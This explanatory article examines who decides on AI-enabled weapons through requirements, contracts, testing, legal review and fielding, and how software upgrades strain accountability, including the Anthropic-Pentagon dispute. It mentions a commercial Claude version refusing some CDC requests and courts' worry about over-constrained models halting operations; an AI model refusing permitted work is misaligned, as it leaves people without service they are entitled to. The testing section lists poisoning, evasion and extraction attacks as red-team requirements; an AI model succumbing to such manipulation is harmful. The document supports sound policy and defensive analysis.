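# Human involvement in acquiring, testing and approving AI-enabled weapons, and accountability after upgrades

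## The weapons, the stages before use and the people who decide

An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon system that uses machine-learned or other AI software to help find, identify, select or engage targets. Before a military unit receives one, a series of people decide what it must do, contract for it, build it, test it, check its legality and approve it. Their decisions determine much of what the operator can see and do, although debate often centres on the operator. A further difficulty is that the weapon's software can change after all these people have finished their work.

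In a hypothetical case, an army brigade receives loitering munitions, small drones that circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it. Each carries a recognition model, software trained on labelled pictures to pick out armoured vehicles. Some months later, enemy crews begin to cover their vehicles with netting, and the model fails to recognise them. The manufacturer retrains it on new pictures and sends the new version to the brigade. The weapon's airframe, warhead and name stay the same, but the official who approved it had test results only for the old model. That approval may have been broad enough to cover the new model. If it was not, either no one approved the updated weapon, or the approval came from whoever released the software or from the commander who let the unit install it.

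An upgrade here means any change made after approval to a weapon's software, model, data, settings, targets or permitted use. An update is an upgrade delivered as software.

### Classes of weapon

"AI-enabled" describes how a weapon works, while the other common labels describe what the operator still has to do. Many writers take those labels from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

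An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy radar transmitters from the early 1990s, arguably met this definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Homing in on a radar signal doesn't require a trained recognition model, so a weapon can be autonomous with hardly any AI.

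Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, which means they are designed so that operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Phalanx, the radar-guided gun that warships use against incoming missiles, can operate in this way, firing by itself while the crew is able to halt it.

A weapon system is semi-autonomous if the military intends it to engage only the individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a US loitering munition, were semi-autonomous. An operator did most of the flying, and the guidance system could pursue a selected target even after the radio link failed. The AI-enabled quadcopters that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025 were also semi-autonomous, according to the published account. Their software could correct the flight path without a radio link and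 use computer vision to rank targets, while operators chose the final target groups on their screens.

The word "intends" matters because the same hardware can fall into different classes depending on a setting and an operating procedure. The US manufacturer Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", meaning that the drone can run the whole mission while a person watches and may intervene. That would make them operator-supervised autonomous weapons. But in a 2023 interview recounted by Just Security, Anduril's chief executive described an operator who must make the final decision on each target. By that description, the same drones are semi-autonomous. Outsiders may find it very hard to establish which procedure a unit followed. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Turkish Kargu-2 drones engaging retreating forces in Libya without a data link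 to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this.

The wording of an order can also change whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous. Under the US definitions, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a particular model of tank is not. An operator who sends a munition against the column at a bridge is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the order is to attack any tank of that model in the valley, and the munition picks which one, the weapon is autonomous. In an intermediate case, where a formation scatters in the twenty minutes before the drones arrive, the policy does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for its tanks one by one.

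These definitions may change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that orders the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported. The Pentagon had 90 days to do so and does not appear to have published a new version.

### From requirement to fielding

The people who decide have different titles in different countries. The US arrangements are the example here because the directive that sets them out is public.

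A weapon begins as a requirement. Combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or a field such as special operations, report what they need through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who assesses the military requirement. Officials responsible for research and for AI then oversee efforts to make requirements specific enough to test. At this stage, all of these people can still change any part of the plan, including whether to build the weapon at all. Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle*, argue that many of the most consequential choices are made here, long before anyone writes code, when an organisation sets the acceptable risk and divides tasks between people and machines. If nobody raises the question of human control at this point, the level of control is set by default when the requirement is written.

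At the next stage, contracting, a programme manager in the armed service and a contracting officer turn the requirement into obligations for a company. They can still choose the supplier and settle what the government may later inspect, retrain or switch off. After signature, the government must negotiate anything further it wants, and usually pay for it. The offices involved are also changing. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. Anyone who reconstructs a decision later therefore needs the organisation chart from when it was made.

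Engineers make the decisions during development, supervised by the programme manager. They choose the images used to train the software, the score at which it reports a tank, and what the operator's screen displays. Officials at later stages usually see only the results of these choices. Formal development begins at "Milestone B" for major US programmes and at the end of the preliminary design review for others. Certain autonomous weapons need approval from top defence officials, known as senior review, before formal development begins and again before fielding.

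Testing includes verification, which checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether it does what its users need. The armed services carry out the trials. A separate Department of Defense official, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, approves the operational test plans of major programmes and of others under that office's oversight. Testers cannot redesign the weapon, but if they report that it failed, or that it worked only in open country by day, they limit what the official approving the weapon can responsibly sign.

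A legal review is a state's examination of whether it can use a new or modified weapon lawfully. Many states must conduct one under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. In the United States, the heads of the military departments must ensure that lawyers carry one out. The lawyers can object to the weapon or advise limits on its use, but their influence on its design depends on when they first see it. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) reports that the review in Australia typically comes late in the acquisition process, which leaves no room to work through successive designs with the manufacturer. The US senior review avoids part of this problem by requiring a preliminary legal review before formal development.

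The approving official can refuse, agree, or agree with conditions. For weapons outside the senior review, this official belongs to the ordinary acquisition chain, and the department's guidance is supposed to require a written record of why the weapon is exempt from that review. The approval covers the approved baseline, meaning the exact version, targets, environments and uses. If an approval names only the product, the next official cannot tell whether it covers a later version.

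Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. A prototype that a unit takes into operations counts as fielded, however its programme is labelled. Before fielding, the armed service must certify that the operators have had suitable training. Once the weapon is fielded, a commander decides whether, when and where to use it, but must use it only in ways it was designed, tested and approved for. A US commander may not switch a semi-autonomous weapon to an autonomous mode that needs senior review unless the mode has been approved through that review.

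So people can change less at each stage, starting with the whole concept and ending with only the time and place of use. An upgrade disrupts this sequence. With the loitering munition, an engineer at the manufacturer has the same freedom to make changes after fielding that engineers had during development, but the testers, lawyers and approving officials may have moved on to other programmes.

### The UN chart and the IEEE framework

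Diplomats arrived at a similar list of stages. The states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers, set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons. In April 2018 its chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, released a pie chart of the phases in which human control could matter. Delegates came to call it the "sunrise" diagram, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* relates. It had four phases, and several delegations asked for more; the United Kingdom wanted national policies included. By the end of the August meeting the chart had six "touch points", which the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) numbers as follows:

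- 0: political decisions taken before development starts
- 1: the research and engineering work
- 2: trials of the weapon and its certification
- 3: deployment, together with the training of users and the arrangements for command
- 4: use of the weapon, including the power to call off an attack
- 5: a review of how the weapon performed in use

Neither upgrades nor the contract has its own touch point. However, the group agreed in the same report that states must review modifications that significantly change the use of an existing weapon.

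It also drafted a set of guiding principles, which the treaty's states parties adopted in November 2019, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Under one of them, humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and states should consider this across the weapon's entire life cycle. The principles are not legally binding and are separate from the draft text that later came out of the same talks. The phrase "entire life cycle" matters for upgrades because it means that states should consider human responsibility after the first approval as well.

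*A Framework for Human Decision-Making through the Lifecycle* (2024), from the standards association of the international engineering body IEEE, divides a weapon's lifecycle more finely. It is meant to help people identify the technical considerations behind legal requirements and determine who is responsible at each point. *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a practical guide from the AutoPractices Project that draws on 49 specialists, lists the framework's nine stages: before development; research and development; procurement; testing; education, training and fitting the system to its users; political and strategic considerations; operational command; tactical employment; and review, reuse or retirement. The stages need not occur in sequence. Under this framework, the retrained munition would return from tactical employment to research and development, then go through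 testing and training again before a unit flies it.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2025), a US policy group, has urged the Pentagon to adopt a common framework whose first four stages match IEEE's. The field is small, which weakens this agreement as evidence. Ingvild Bode, who leads the AutoPractices Project and co-wrote the article by Dorsey and colleagues, also co-chaired the IEEE group (author's note to Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*).

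Different disciplines also use the term "life cycle" differently. Dorsey and colleagues point out that engineers mean an ordered sequence from planning to decommissioning, with maintenance near the end. Lawyers and political scientists tend to mean a continuing process in which institutions, norms and technology keep acting on one another. The difference matters for upgrades, because someone who treats an upgrade as maintenance will look for a technician's signature, while someone who sees the life cycle as a continuing process will ask whether the requirement, the legal review and the approval still hold.

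### Kinds of upgrade

Six kinds of upgrade cover most of what can happen to the munition in the example.

| Kind of upgrade | What changes | In the loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Code that did not do what its specification required | The battery warning now appears at the right charge |
| Retraining on new data | The learned values inside the model, for the same task | The model recognises the same vehicles under netting |
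| New target class | The kinds of object that the weapon may treat as targets | Supply trucks join armoured vehicles on the list |
| New operating mode | What the weapon does without the operator | The drone may attack without the operator's confirmation |
| Replacement of the underlying model | The whole recognition software | A model with a different design takes over the task |
| Learning in service | The model's values, during operations | Each drone adjusts to what its camera records |

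One release can contain several of these kinds of change. The labels also describe a change's purpose, which may differ from its effect. Retraining a model to detect targets under netting could unintentionally alter how it classifies a tractor under a tarpaulin. A new operating mode can move the weapon from the semi-autonomous class to the autonomous one. If the software can already recognise trucks, adding them as a target class may require only a change of setting, with no new code. Learning in service is the hardest kind of change to fit into any approval process, because no finished version exists for a tester to examine or an official to approve before the weapon uses it. Some delegations in the 2018 talks raised the possibility that such a system might redefine its own targets.

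US policy makes the ability to change certain autonomous weapons a condition of approval, even though freezing a weapon at its approved baseline would avoid all this. Before such a weapon goes into service, the senior officials must verify that tests have shown that technicians can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

### Forms of accountability

Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision, be judged on it and bear consequences. If the retrained munition hits the tractor and kills its driver, four processes might follow.

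Legal accountability means that a court or court-martial tries an individual operator, commander or official for a crime. Under command accountability, commanders answer to their superiors for their orders and their supervision of subordinates, and a superior can discipline or remove them even where no crime took place. The two overlap, because a commander's failure to prevent or punish crimes can itself be a crime. Institutional accountability applies to organisations such as the programme office, the test agency or the manufacturer, which may have to answer to inspectors, legislators or the customer and can lose authority, money or a contract. A state answers to other states when its forces breach international law, and may owe reparation. None of these processes replaces the others; for example, a government could compensate the driver's family without finding out who released the model.

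Finding that out requires records. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025), a general scheme for AI in any sector, treats accountability as the ability to trace every AI decision and model change to defined human roles. Traceability is necessary but does not meet the full definition, since being named in a log does not oblige anyone to explain a decision or bear a consequence. Naming more people does not always help either. Assaad and Hepworth (2025) compare an AI-enabled system to an aircraft, which cannot operate without its designers, manufacturers, regulators, maintainers and pilots, and conclude that the system includes all of them. This is a sound reason to look beyond the operator, but it also gives each participant someone else to blame.

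The worry is that upgrades dilute accountability. With each release, more people have shaped the weapon and fewer of them understand all of it. The official who approved the original can fairly say that the upgraded version is a different weapon. At worst, this creates a responsibility gap, in which the weapon causes harm but nobody had enough control or knowledge to be fairly held responsible.

The opposite view is that a well-run update process sharpens accountability, because each release requires someone to record what changed, who tested it and who approved it for service. According to the chair's summary of the 2018 UN talks, spreading human control over several stages does not dilute responsibility, provided that accountability runs through each of them. Bode (2026) writes that this would require documentation that passes concerns and risks along the chain of command, and feedback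 from the people who use the weapon to those who made the earlier decisions.

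## Writing human judgment into requirements and contracts

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Engineers can't build to that phrase or fail a weapon in testing because of it. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, quote Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads the policy as requiring people to take part in deciding how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, but not to control it by hand. On her reading, a commander who studies an area and then launches a weapon that finds its own targets could satisfy the policy.

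The wording is loose because no single rule would suit both the crew of a ship under missile attack, which has seconds to act, and a brigade hunting tanks near a village, which may have half an hour. But the phrase causes trouble when it passes unchanged into the requirement for a particular weapon. Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, made a similar complaint about a bill that uses the same words. He told Responsible Statecraft, in *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, that leaving "appropriate" undefined would probably make the law meaningless.

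### From a phrase to a measurable requirement

Suppose the army in the earlier example wants a supervised mode for its loitering munition. The operator draws a box on a map, the munition picks an armoured vehicle inside it, and the operator can stop the attack. The programme office could replace the phrase with the requirements below, in which all numbers are illustrative.

| Subject | Illustrative requirement |
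|---|---|
| Area and time | The munition attacks only inside a box of at most 2 km by 2 km, and only within 15 minutes of the operator's order |
| Display | The screen shows a live picture in which the chosen vehicle is at least 40 pixels wide, together with the weapon's operating state |
| Time to stop | The operator has at least 7 seconds between the first such picture and the last moment at which an abort command prevents the strike |
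| Lost link | If the radio link fails for more than 1 second before that last moment, the munition breaks off; after 60 seconds of silence it disarms itself and lands |
| Records | The ground station stores the software version, the pictures, the model's scores and every command, each with its time |

Limits on area and time keep the weapon within what the commander considered. Someone who orders an attack knows roughly who is in the area at that moment, but that knowledge becomes outdated as people move. The directive already requires a weapon to complete its engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's June 2026 bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, uses similar limits. It would ban most autonomous weapons but exempt some supervised ones that defend a defined area or asset for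 a defined period.

The display has to give the operator grounds for disagreeing with the model, which a picture might do but a label that reads "tank, 93%" does not. Showing the weapon's operating state, such as searching, tracking or engaging, lets the operator know whether there is still anything to stop.

A munition that loses its link to the operator can either break off its attack or continue. If it always breaks off, the enemy can protect its tanks with a cheap jammer. If it continues, it may hit something the operator has just tried to spare. The directive narrows the choice for semi-autonomous weapons, which may not select new targets when communications fail.

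Records stored on a munition are lost when it destroys itself, so the ground station must receive them before impact. The requirement should also specify what the munition transmits first when the link is weak. The software version takes almost no space, and without it an investigator can't tell which release chose the target.

The seven seconds are the operator's time, calculated as *R/v − d − p*, where *R* is the distance at which the operator first has a usable picture, *v* is the approach speed, *d* is the round-trip radio delay, and *p* is the time the airframe needs to pull out of its dive.

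In a first design, the picture becomes usable at 400 metres and the munition approaches at 50 metres per second, which leaves 8 seconds to impact. The radio takes 1 second and the pull-out takes 2, so the operator has 5. The design fails because simulator trials show that it takes 7 seconds for 95 out of 100 trained operators to recognise a wrong target and press the button. The manufacturer could slow the approach to 40 metres per second or fit a lens that gives the same picture at 500 metres. Either change would give the operator exactly 7 seconds, but a slower munition is easier to shoot down and a better lens adds weight and cost. The choice between them should preferably be made before production.

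An operator who has seven seconds to intervene may still let an attack run after watching the model pick targets correctly two hundred times. The programme office therefore also needs a requirement on the result, such as that operators stop at least nine in ten of the attacks in which testers have tricked the model into choosing a tractor. Testers can then measure both the time available and the share of attacks stopped in trials with real crews.

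Numerical requirements are most useful once the weapon changes. Suppose the manufacturer slowed the approach to 40 metres per second, and a retrained model can then find vehicles under netting, but only from 300 metres. The operator's time against those vehicles drops to 4.5 seconds. The weapon no longer meets its requirement, even though the screen, radio and abort button are unchanged. Under the original phrase, the same update could have been accepted without anyone noticing the lost time.

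According to Arms Control Today, the draft defence authorization act that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed in June 2026 would require supervision by operators, a means of ending an attack, a fail-safe return to manual control, monitoring data, and records of how the weapon selected its targets. Each requirement would still need a figure for each weapon. The draft largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* reported that the bill would demand human oversight and a manual override until the AI reaches "a reliability threshold". Someone would have to set that threshold and decide whether a retrained model, which has no record of its own, must reach it again.

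### What the acquisition route does to the decision points

A requirement matters only if somebody has to check the weapon against it. How often they have to check depends largely on how the military buys the weapon.

In a major programme, a senior acquisition official decides at three milestones whether work may proceed: before the technology matures, before formal development and before production. At each one, the official can ask whether the operator really gets seven seconds. These reviews add time. A programme may take so many years that the enemy has changed tactics since the requirement was written, and people who need the weapon will look for a way round the process.

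Rapid prototyping is one such way. Congress created the US version in 2015 for prototypes that forces can try out within about five years, and it bypasses most of the usual requirements process and its milestones. Prototyping helps human judgment because operators fly the weapon while engineers can still change it, and they may be the first to report that five seconds are too few. The danger is that a unit likes the prototype and keeps it, so the weapon enters operations without anyone having clearly decided to field it. A programme office can guard against this by stating in the initial plan who must sign before the prototype leaves the test range.

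The software route replaces a few large decisions with many small ones. After a planning phase, the programme delivers working software to its users at least once a year, and often far more frequently. This suits a recognition model that needs retraining every few months. But the official who approved the plan may not see each release, and an engineer can end up making the release decision. The plan has to specify which changes must go back to testers, lawyers or the approving official.

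When a government buys an off-the-shelf product, the company's engineers have already made their design choices. The government can test the product and decline it, or buy it and restrict its use, but it must negotiate any change to the design.

A munition's airframe might be bought off the shelf while its recognition model follows the software acquisition route, and each office may then assume that the other has checked the whole weapon. The Pentagon can also waive its internal checks. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reported that in January 2026 the Pentagon set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. Such a waiver does not by itself release a supplier from a signed contract, which is one reason to write the numbers into the contract too.

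### Contract terms on updates

The specification describes the weapon on the day of delivery. Whether the description still holds a year later depends on five terms.

A version freeze names the exact software that the government accepted and forbids changes without its consent. It keeps the fielded weapon identical to the approved baseline, so the test results continue to apply. Suppliers dislike it because they must maintain an old version for one customer after others have moved to newer ones. A frozen weapon also keeps its security holes and detection failures, such as missing tanks under netting. A sensible contract therefore specifies who can lift the freeze, on what evidence and within how many days.

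A contract clause requiring notice of model changes gives testers time to prepare. It needs to define change broadly, since a new confidence threshold can alter the choice of targets as much as a new model can. A supplier will object that detailed notices reveal trade secrets and that its own subcontractors don't always report what they alter. Gillibrand's bill would make one kind of notice compulsory. Contractors would have 72 hours to report theft of a model, a compromised supply chain or tampering with training data or update mechanisms, and seven days to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour that they had not disclosed before. The duty would apply only to suppliers of "frontier" models, which are large-scale models that the Secretary of Defense designates. It probably wouldn't cover the small recognition model in a munition, and routine retraining doesn't count as an incident,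 so a programme office that wants notice of ordinary updates has to ask for it in the contract.

Logs let investigators reconstruct an attack. Training data lets the government check whether the model was trained on examples such as a tractor under a tarpaulin, and lets another company retrain the model if the first one fails or raises its price. Suppliers fear this second use because the data may be their most valuable asset and may include material licensed from others. The parties can agree to inspection at the supplier's premises, or have a third party hold a copy and release it only under specified conditions. The supplier also needs the logs to improve the model, but sharing them reveals where and how the army fights.

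Test rights let the government test every new version on its own data, including data the supplier has never seen. Without them, the government depends on results from the supplier, which has an interest in making the sale. Suppliers worry that testing will cause delays, that their products will fail in conditions they weren't designed for, and that competitors will see the results.

The remaining term settles who may install updates on weapons in service. A supplier that can install them directly might fix a dangerous fault overnight, and it will argue that any intermediate step leaves soldiers with the faulty version for longer. But it could also change which vehicles the munition attacks before any official has reviewed the change. If the supplier only delivers the update and a government office installs it, at least one official has to approve it.

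A lawsuit by the AI company Anthropic contains an unusually detailed public account of such an arrangement. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its general-purpose language model, Claude, since 2024. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found unrebutted evidence that Anthropic could not do so. The model does not change once installed, and Anthropic cannot access it or see what users ask. To change anything, Anthropic must train a new model to replace the old one entirely. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test the replacement before it is approved for operations, and Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests.

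For a weapon, such terms would protect the approved baseline well. They would also prevent the supplier from repairing an urgent fault on its own, so the government would need people ready to test and install a fix.

### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

A contract can also limit what the buyer does with the product. The Pentagon has moved to exclude such limits. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy signed by Secretary Hegseth. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes the strategy as one of three coordinated memoranda that set an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed. The strategy instructs officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every departmental contract for AI services. The provision concerns only uses, so a supplier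 that accepts it can still negotiate about notice, logs and updates.

In talks that began in autumn 2025, Anthropic kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans but gave up most of its other restrictions. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses, and it refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, which lets the department exclude it from sensitive contracts. According to Responsible Statecraft, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX have all agreed to allow use for "all lawful purposes" on classified networks.

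The government argues that decisions about how the armed forces fight belong to people chosen by voters, not to suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. If that account is right, a company employee could have held up an operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a system that missions depend on.

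Anthropic accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. Its argument about weapons concerned reliability. It had trained and tested Claude, knew how the model failed, and did not think Claude could yet carry out autonomous warfare safely. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the limits were based on knowledge of "how these particular models behave" and offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its values, so its motives were not purely technical.

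The two positions concern different questions. One is factual, such as whether a model can tell a tank from a tractor, and the company that trained the model may well know most about it. The other is whether to accept a known rate of error in war, which is for the state to decide. Requiring that a use be lawful settles neither question, because a use can be lawful in principle even if no one has tested the model for it. A contract could separate the questions by requiring the supplier to disclose the conditions in which its model fails, and a named official to record the reasons for using it in those conditions. The supplier would have no veto, but the official would find it much harder to claim ignorance later.

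The department can waive its own safeguards, but it needs the supplier's agreement to change a contractual ban. Even so, the ban in this case was weaker than it looks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used Claude.

### The present legal status

The courts have so far disagreed, partly because Hegseth relied on two statutes. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, set aside the designation made under one of them. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had misread the statute. She also stressed that the department could still choose another supplier.

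On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and make operations fail. Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic can't access an installed model doesn't fully resolve this concern, because training can build refusals into the model. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the CDC, the US public health agency, until the company and its partners fixed the problem. Tests before installation should catch many such refusals, and Judge Lin observed that the government had not explained why those tests would be insufficient.

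The appeals court's reading of "supply chain risk" matters more to other suppliers than the outcome for Anthropic does. The statute covers sabotage and other manipulation of a system, and the majority held that this requires no hostile motive. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, reports Judge Karen Henderson's objection in dissent that a contractor would now count as a risk merely for being willing and able to enforce restrictions the department finds unreasonable. If the ruling stands, a weapons supplier that knows its model fails at dusk may prefer to report this as a test result rather than prohibit use at dusk in the contract.

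The ruling may not stand. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

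Congress could narrow what "any lawful use" permits without amending any contract, because the clause would not cover a use that Congress had banned. Gillibrand's bill would do this for most autonomous weapons. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, from March 2026, would put the undefined phrase into statute by forbidding autonomous killing "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". It would also let the Secretary of Defense waive the ban in extraordinary circumstances.

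### The model assessment framework

Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence authorization act, which is already law, requires the Pentagon to develop a common method for judging AI models. According to Basumallik and colleagues, a team under the department's Chief Digital and AI Officer must write standards for performance, documentation, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. It must also write guidelines for evaluating models the department is considering buying, match the depth of each assessment to the risk of the final use, and create a process for approving uses. Programme offices could eventually use these standards and guidelines as a ready-made basis for test rights and documentation clauses.

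The deadline for setting up the team was 1 June 2026, and the framework is due a year later. The department has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems, while developers release new models many times a year. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 also gave the Pentagon 120 days to speed up its purchase of advanced models. Basumallik and colleagues say it is unclear how this fits with the team's slower work. They add that Congress set no minimum performance standard and left terms such as "governance structures" undefined.

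The definition of a major system suits weapons poorly because it covers only systems with at least 500 users a year in the department and excludes those still in research or testing. A program that drafts emails for a headquarters would easily qualify, but a brigade's loitering munition might have only sixty trained operators, and the duty to assess major systems would then not cover it, even if its model could kill many people. Basumallik and colleagues urge Congress to ask how the department will assess systems below the threshold. The same question applies to updates, which none of the duties they list expressly mentions. Until the department answers, the programme office has to write its own assessment requirements into the contract, including a new assessment for each new version of the model.

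## Testing the weapon and its operators before fielding

A requirement such as "the operator has at least seven seconds to stop the attack" is useful only if somebody runs a trial that the weapon can fail. The loitering munition needs several kinds of trial because no affordable one covers the recognition model, the airframe, the enemy and the operator together. Testers usually begin with the cheapest trial, which tests the model on its own, and work towards trials in which crews use the real weapon.

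### From stored pictures to live trials

Testers first run the model on pictures that were not used to develop it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled systems, divides the data into four sets. Developers fit the model on a training set and adjust its settings on a validation set. They share a test set with the government's testers, so that both sides measure the same thing. The testers keep an independent test set to themselves, and it must not contain anything from the other three.

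Keeping the test set secret matters because a company that tries fifty versions of a model on the same pictures, and delivers the one with the best score, has partly selected for luck. Even a hidden set becomes less useful if testers report detailed results after every attempt, because the developers can then tune the model to it.

The manual calls for several scores, including recall and precision. Recall is the share of armoured vehicles that the model detects. Precision is the share of the vehicles it flags as armoured that actually are, and it depends on how many other vehicles are present. Suppose a model detects 95% of armoured vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its precision is about 98%. In a valley with fifty civilian vehicles for every armoured one, its precision drops to about 49%, so slightly more than half of the vehicles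 it flags are civilian.

Testers can easily run a model on a hundred thousand pictures, but this doesn't show how the munition will act on the results. Engineers often compress a model to fit a drone's small computer, which can change the model's output. The guidance system may also behave badly when the model's label for a vehicle switches rapidly between "tank" and "unknown".

The next step is simulation, which places the software in a computer model of the drone, its radio link and the terrain. Testers can repeat one attack a thousand times with the sun a little lower each time, or cut the link half a second before impact. They can also search for combinations of conditions that cause failures. If six conditions, such as light, range and type of camouflage, have four values each, there are 4,096 combinations, but about twenty well-chosen scenarios include every pair of values at least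 once. This technique, called combinatorial testing, is good at finding faults that appear when two conditions meet, but it can miss faults that need three.

A simulation contains only what its builders put in. If simulated netting looks smoother than real netting, a thousand successful simulated runs are weak evidence of how the weapon will perform with real netting. The Department of Defense manual therefore requires testers to check how faithfully the simulation represents the weapon and its surroundings. Testers can do this by flying some real trials, replaying them in the simulation and comparing the results.

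Live trials expose the weapon to conditions nobody thought to simulate, such as mud on the lens or a battery that fades in the cold. In developmental tests, engineers look for faults to fix, while in operational tests, troops use the weapon under realistic conditions. Neither kind of test has to destroy a munition every time, since testers can answer most questions about target choice with one that carries a dummy warhead and breaks off its attack at the last moment. But a test range does not closely resemble an inhabited valley, and few programmes can afford thousands of flights.

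The Department of Defense directive also requires confidence that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". To check this, testers need a team that plays the enemy and may change its methods after each round. The manual lists four techniques that such tests must include. Data poisoning means corrupting the data the model learns from. Evasion means deceiving the finished model, for example with a paint pattern that makes a tank look like a lorry. An enemy who recovers an unexploded munition might also query the system to learn about it (interrogation) and pull information out of it (extraction).

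These trials don't yield an ordinary failure rate, because an enemy looks for the weapon's weakest case instead of drawing one at random. A more useful result is a record of the knowledge of the model, time and equipment the team needed to defeat the weapon. If two soldiers with a tarpaulin defeated it in an afternoon, the approving official needs to know that more than any average score. If a team fails after a month, the trial shows only that the weapon can resist a month of that team's effort.

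### How many clean trials a rare failure needs

Suppose testers place a tractor in the search area again and again, and the munition never attacks it. Let *p* be the true probability that it attacks the tractor in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

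(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large *n* the bound is about 3/*n*. The number of trials needed for a given bound *p* is *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

| Failure rate to rule out | Wrong attacks per 1,000 encounters at that rate | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
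| 10% | 100 | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 10 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

At four flights a day, 299 trials take about eleven weeks and 2,995 take more than two years. Testers therefore rely on simulation for rare failures, which makes the simulation's fidelity very important.

The bound means that a weapon with a failure rate of 1% or more would get through 299 trials without a failure at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that the weapon has a 95% chance of being safe. If a programme repeats a failed series until one has no failures, the weapon gets extra chances to pass, so the test report has to include every series.

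An error rate can also sound misleadingly low, depending on what counts as a trial. If a munition has a 0.1% chance of wrongly choosing each civilian vehicle it encounters, the chance of at least one wrong choice on a flight that passes 200 of them is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%.

Independence is the assumption that programmes violate most easily. Tractor pictures from one flight share the same light, camera and tractor, so if the model gets the first right it will probably get the rest right too. A common approximation for the number of independent trials divides the number of pictures by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number per flight and *r* is the correlation between them. If 3,000 pictures come from thirty flights, with a hundred from each and a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 59 independent trials. The bound is then about 5%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent pictures.

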